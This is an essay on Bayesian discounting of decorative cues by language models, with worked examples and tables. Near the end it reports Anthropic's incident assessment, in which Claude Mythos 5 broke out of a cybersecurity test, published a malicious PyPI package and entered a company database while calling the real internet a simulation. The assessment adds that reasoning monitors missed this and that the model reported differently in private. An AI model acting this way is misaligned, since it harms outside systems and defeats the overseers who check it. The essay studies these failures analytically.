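Suppose a training set has 500 true claims and 500 false ones. The model can roughly check each claim's content, and 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones pass. 400 of the true claims and 100 of the false ones are fluent, and the rest are clumsy. Passing the check and being fluent each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If style and the check are independent among true claims and among false ones, the best-scoring model adds 6.0 decibans for each, and subtracts 6.0 for a failed check or a clumsy style.

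Suppose the developers randomly choose 150 of the fluent true claims to rewrite clumsily and 150 of the clumsy false claims to rewrite fluently, without changing their content. The true and false groups each then have 250 fluent and 250 clumsy claims. Fluency now has a ratio of 1, so the best-scoring model gives it no weight. The last two columns of the table give each model's Brier score, where lower is better.

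| Training data | Weight of passing the check | Weight of fluency | Probability for a fluent claim that fails the check | Error where fluency tracks truth | Error where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and truth correlated | 6.0 decibans | 6.0 decibans | 50% | 0.118 | 0.215 |
| Style and truth balanced | 6.0 decibans | 0 | 20% | 0.160 | 0.160 |

Balancing makes the second model do worse wherever fluent writing is a sign of truth, but its error stays the same when liars learn to write well. Since language models can now make any claim fluent, a developer has good reason to prefer the second model for text from unknown authors. If a model has some information about where a text came from, it could do better still by learning when fluency is informative. The training data would then need to include sources for which fluency indicates truth and sources for which it doesn't, with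 labels that distinguish the two.

Both kinds of rewriting are necessary. If the developers added only fluent falsehoods, fluent writing could become more common among false claims than true ones, and the model would learn to treat good writing as a sign of falsehood. Something similar happened when Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which structured answers always lost.

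### Selective discounting or blanket scepticism

Few of these experiments measured responses to both misleading and good evidence, so most of them can't distinguish selective discounting from blanket scepticism.

| Method | Response to misleading material | Response to good evidence | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Followed fewer wrong suggestions | Right suggestions not tested; one model refused more harmless requests | Unclear |
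| Training only to resist persuasion | Adopted less misinformation | Rejected most corrections | Blanket scepticism |
| Training on persuasive tactics | Large gains in some models | All messages were misleading | Unclear |
| Balanced persuasion training | Kept more right answers | Accepted more corrections | Selective |
| Bayesian teaching | None in the training task | Learned more from each choice | Better inference, untested on cues |
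| Rewarding accurate probabilities | None in the training tasks | Reported more accurate probabilities | Better inference, untested on cues |

The best evidence of selective discounting comes from balanced persuasion training, but that training distinguished right from wrong answers rather than probative from decorative features. A harder test would pair wrong answers with good arguments and right answers with bad ones.

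Developers could also combine these methods. They could write reports about invented claims, set the likelihood ratio of each feature, and reward the model for reporting the resulting probability. They could then use consistency training on pairs of reports that differ only in a feature with a ratio of 1. A fair test would use cues that never appeared in training, since GPT-3.5's continued sensitivity to the order of answers suggests that success on one cue may not carry over to a very different one.

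## The argument for discounting and the objections to it

Developers may be able to train a model to disregard a photograph of macadamias, but that doesn't settle whether they should. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. A belief should move only as far as the likelihood ratio of the new evidence warrants.
2. Once a reader knows what a message says, cues such as photographs, fluent wording and a confident tone have a ratio close to 1.
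3. A system can tell how much of its response to a message is due to a cue.
4. Discounting the cue prevents more error than it causes.

The first premise is about how we ought to form beliefs. The others are factual, and they can be true of photographs but false of expert endorsements.

### How far a belief should move

A reader who lets a decorative photograph change a probability can accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose the reader gives the claim about macadamias a probability of 43%, and a photograph on the next page will raise that to 53%. Before turning the page, the reader would accept 43 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Afterwards, the reader would buy it back for 53 cents, losing 10 cents whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and nobody can construct one against a reader who always follows the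 likelihood ratio.

The usual objection to this rule is that it requires probabilities nobody knows, such as how likely a given newspaper would be to print a given claim if it were false. But a reader can know that a stock photograph has a likelihood ratio of 1 without knowing the ratio for anything else in the article. The objection is more serious for a physician's endorsement, which deserves some weight that a reader can only estimate.

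People who use chatbots seem to want something like this rule. In the survey by Ashkinaze and colleagues, support for updating more on reliable sources and accurate claims was similar across age, gender, education, income and political party. Developers therefore have a reason to care about the rule, though a survey can't show that it is correct.

### When a cue keeps some of its value

An argument makes the speaker's tone uninformative only for a listener who can check all of it. For the earlier listener, whose checks were right 80% of the time, a confident tone still had a likelihood ratio of about 1.34, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 57%.

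So the second premise is true of a stock photograph or the colour of the print, only roughly true of confidence, and often false of expertise. This doesn't defeat the argument, but it means the size of the discount should depend on the cue and on how good the check was.

Readers can give too much weight to a cue that keeps some value when it appears with others. A message may be fluent, confident and neatly formatted because a skilled writer or a language model produced it. If each feature has a likelihood ratio of 1.34 on its own, a reader who treats the three as independent will multiply the odds by 2.4 and go from 50% to 71%. If all three reflect the same skill, the reader should only go to 57%.

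### Finding out how much a cue contributed

The third premise looks doubtful if it means that a model can report what influenced it. Model judges have explained their verdicts without mentioning the labels that swayed them. A model can also notice a problem with the evidence and still be swayed by it. In one of Pradhan and Goley's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that something seemed off about the analyst's impossibly narrow interval, then moved more than 80% of the way to the analyst's figure.

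Instead of introspecting, a system can make the same comparison that researchers make. It can give one copy of a model the article with the photograph and another copy the article without it, then use the second answer. This takes twice as much computation, and more if the answers vary so much that each version needs several runs.

Guessing at the correction would be riskier. A model that detected the photograph's bias, but not its size, might subtract 3 decibans from its 53% estimate when the right correction was 1.8. The new estimate would be 36%, which is 7 points below the unbiased 43%, compared with an original error of 10 points.

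The comparison works best for cues that are easy to remove. Deleting a photograph leaves the text unchanged, but rewriting a confident paragraph in a neutral tone can change what it claims. For example, "the drug works" and "the drug appears to work" differ in content as well as in confidence.

### Three rules for a confident speaker

Whether discounting prevents more error than it causes depends on who is speaking. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and honest speakers confidently state 80% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. A reader can ignore the speaker's tone, always give it the weight that was justified in training, or check the argument and use the tone only where checking is impossible.

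First suppose that no argument can be checked. A reader who ignores the tone says 50% every time, for a Brier score, or average squared error, of 0.250. A reader who uses it says 62% after a confident claim and 29% after an unsure one. Since 65% of the claims are confident, the score is

0.65 × 0.615 × 0.385 + 0.35 × 0.286 × 0.714 = 0.225

Now suppose every false claim is stated confidently and the reader gives tone the same weight as before. The reader then assigns each false claim a 62% probability of being true, for a squared error of 0.379. The average error on true claims is still 0.220, so the overall score is 0.300, which is worse than ignoring tone.

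The last two columns of the table assume that readers can check half of the arguments and that all three do. As in the earlier example, 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones have good arguments. A perfect check of the argument then gives a score of 0.160 on its own.

| Rule | Nothing checkable, honest speakers | Nothing checkable, all false claims confident | Half checkable, honest speakers | Half checkable, all false claims confident |
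|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the tone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Always use the learned weight | 0.225 | 0.300 | 0.197 | 0.245 |
| Use the tone only where checking is impossible | 0.225 | 0.300 | 0.193 | 0.230 |

Once some arguments can be checked, the third rule does better than the second with either kind of speaker, because the second counts the tone again after the argument has accounted for it. Whether the third rule also does better than ignoring the tone depends on how many false claims are stated confidently.

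With nothing checkable, the learned weight does better than ignoring the tone as long as fewer than about two-thirds of false claims are confident. Yet a confident tone remains evidence for a claim until that share reaches 80%. Between those two points, a reader does better to ignore a genuinely informative cue than to keep trusting it as much as before. (Trusting it a little would be better still.)

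A reader who knew that all false claims had become confident could score 0.222, because an unsure tone would then guarantee that a claim was true. The damage comes from using an out-of-date weight. This is a particular worry for language models, which learn such weights in training and may later read text from writers who have changed their habits.

The third rule also has a weakness, because it relies entirely on the check. A check that is right only 80% of the time scores 0.218 by itself, hardly better than the tone alone. With honest speakers, giving the tone its remaining weight after the check would lower the score to 0.206. A model with only a rough check should therefore still give the tone some weight, at least for speakers with no reason to mislead.

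### Vividness and how bad something is

Someone who reads a survivor's description of a flood may learn what it is like to go through one, which the number of damaged houses didn't convey. This bears on how bad a flood would be, and a decision depends on that as much as on the probability. The argument so far has considered a vivid account only as a possible source of error about facts.

Suppose a town official is considering flood defences that cost 10 units. The chance of a flood is 5%, and the official first thinks a flood would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units, so the defences aren't worth building. After reading survivors' accounts, the official decides that the harm would be closer to 300 units. The expected harm is now 15 units, so the defences are worth building, even though the chance of a flood is still 5%.

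An official who instead raised the *probability* to 15% would also build the defences, but would then hold a false belief about floods, which will cause trouble when the town buys insurance. A model advising the official should therefore report the probability and the harm separately, and let the survivors' accounts affect only its estimate of the harm. A researcher could test whether a model does this by asking it for both estimates before and after it reads a vivid account.

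I don't think this makes vividness a reliable guide to value either. An official who responds only to what is vivid will neglect the slow effects of higher taxes or a closed clinic, which are harder to photograph than a flood. It is also unclear how much a language model learns from one more description of suffering when its training included many. Still, a model that discarded such accounts as mere emotion could underestimate harms that people care about.

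### When there is no time to check

Checking takes time and money, so relying on a cue can be reasonable. In the example above, a perfect check lowers the average squared error from 0.225 to 0.160. If a squared error of 1 would cost someone $100, the check is worth about $6.50 per claim, which justifies a quick search but not an hour with a specialist. For a drug dose, where the same error might cost $100,000, the check would be worth about $6,500, which is enough to justify the specialist.

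This justifies using a cue that carries some information, such as the tone of an honest speaker. It doesn't justify relying on a decorative photograph, since ignoring the photograph is just as quick. A shortcut can also discourage the checks that would correct it, as when people with confident advisers were less likely to pay for feedback. A model should therefore decide whether to check a claim by what is at stake, not by how confidently the claim is stated.

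### Discounting real evidence

An AI system that can dismiss a photograph as uninformative can also dismiss a warning in the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must retrieve secret information from a target machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open.

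In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulation. After finding several real internet domains, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

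Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real system. It did the same for an internal research model involved in another of the incidents.

| Model | Output it described as real during the incident | Output separate copies judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
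| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable. The separate copies had to answer the question, whereas Mythos 5 said nothing about it for 27% of its actions. But when it did address the question, it almost always described the output as simulated (72% of all actions). Mythos 5 had also seen the prompt, which gave it a real reason to expect a simulation, and the copies had not.

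That reason could not justify so large a gap. Mythos 5 in effect reasoned that a good simulation would look just like the real internet, which would give every sign of reality a ratio of 1, but most simulations are not that good. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 95% likely, and only one simulation in ten would reproduce some sign of the real internet, such as a genuine security certificate. Seeing that sign has a ratio of 10 and raises the probability that the internet is real from 5% to 34%. Further signs of the same kind add less, because an elaborate simulation that had one would probably have the others. Even so, the model should have become much less sure that it was in a simulation, but its answers moved in the opposite direction. When Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked about real-world effects, the share of answers that acknowledged they were possible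 peaked at about 88%, soon after the model had decided to upload the package, and was near zero by the time the model published the package.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and suspects that it came partly from momentum. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came at the end of the transcript, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns after it. When questioned, the research model admitted to at least some bias every time. In one reply it said that it had demanded impossibly strong evidence that the internet was real while accepting evidence of a simulation at face value.

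The incidents differ from the macadamia case because a security certificate is part of the content, unlike a stock photograph. They are still a reason for caution about training models to discount evidence. A model can easily dismiss whatever blocks its task as not being evidence, and practice at discounting evidence might make it do this more often.

They also bear on whether a system can tell what is influencing it. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, but it now says it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one follow-up question, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read. Separate copies of the model that saw only the evidence gave a better indication than the model's own account.

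A second reader helps only if it doesn't read the first model's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

Correct beliefs would not have been enough to keep Mythos 5 from acting outside the test environment, either. When the researchers edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

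At one point Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, and when asked why it was continuing, it lowered this to "1 to 2% or less". If attacking a real company is a thousand times as bad as abandoning an exercise, a model should stop if the chance that its target is real is above about 0.1%, so Mythos 5 should probably have stopped even by its lower estimate.

In a simulated version of the exercise, newer models still took severely harmful actions, but less often. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced it on a separate test.

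### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". But tone and style may adapt to hints in the conversation. A model that followed this would let a user's confident manner affect how it phrased an answer but not what it presented as fact.

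According to the same document, OpenAI wants its models to express calibrated uncertainty. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. The revision of August 18, 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for prompts that assert a falsehood and then ask about it. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, so none of this is evidence about how they actually weigh cues.

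The rules on untrusted material in OpenAI's Model Spec mostly concern whose instructions have authority, which is a different problem from how to weigh vivid evidence. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarizes the order of authority as platform, developers, users, then guidelines, with untrusted data ignored by default. In October 2025, OpenAI added that models may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

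An order of authority determines whose instructions a model follows, not whose claims it should believe. A web page has no right to instruct a model, but its report of a train strike may be good evidence of one. Conversely, the people who ran the cybersecurity tests had the right to set Claude's task but were wrong about the internet connection.
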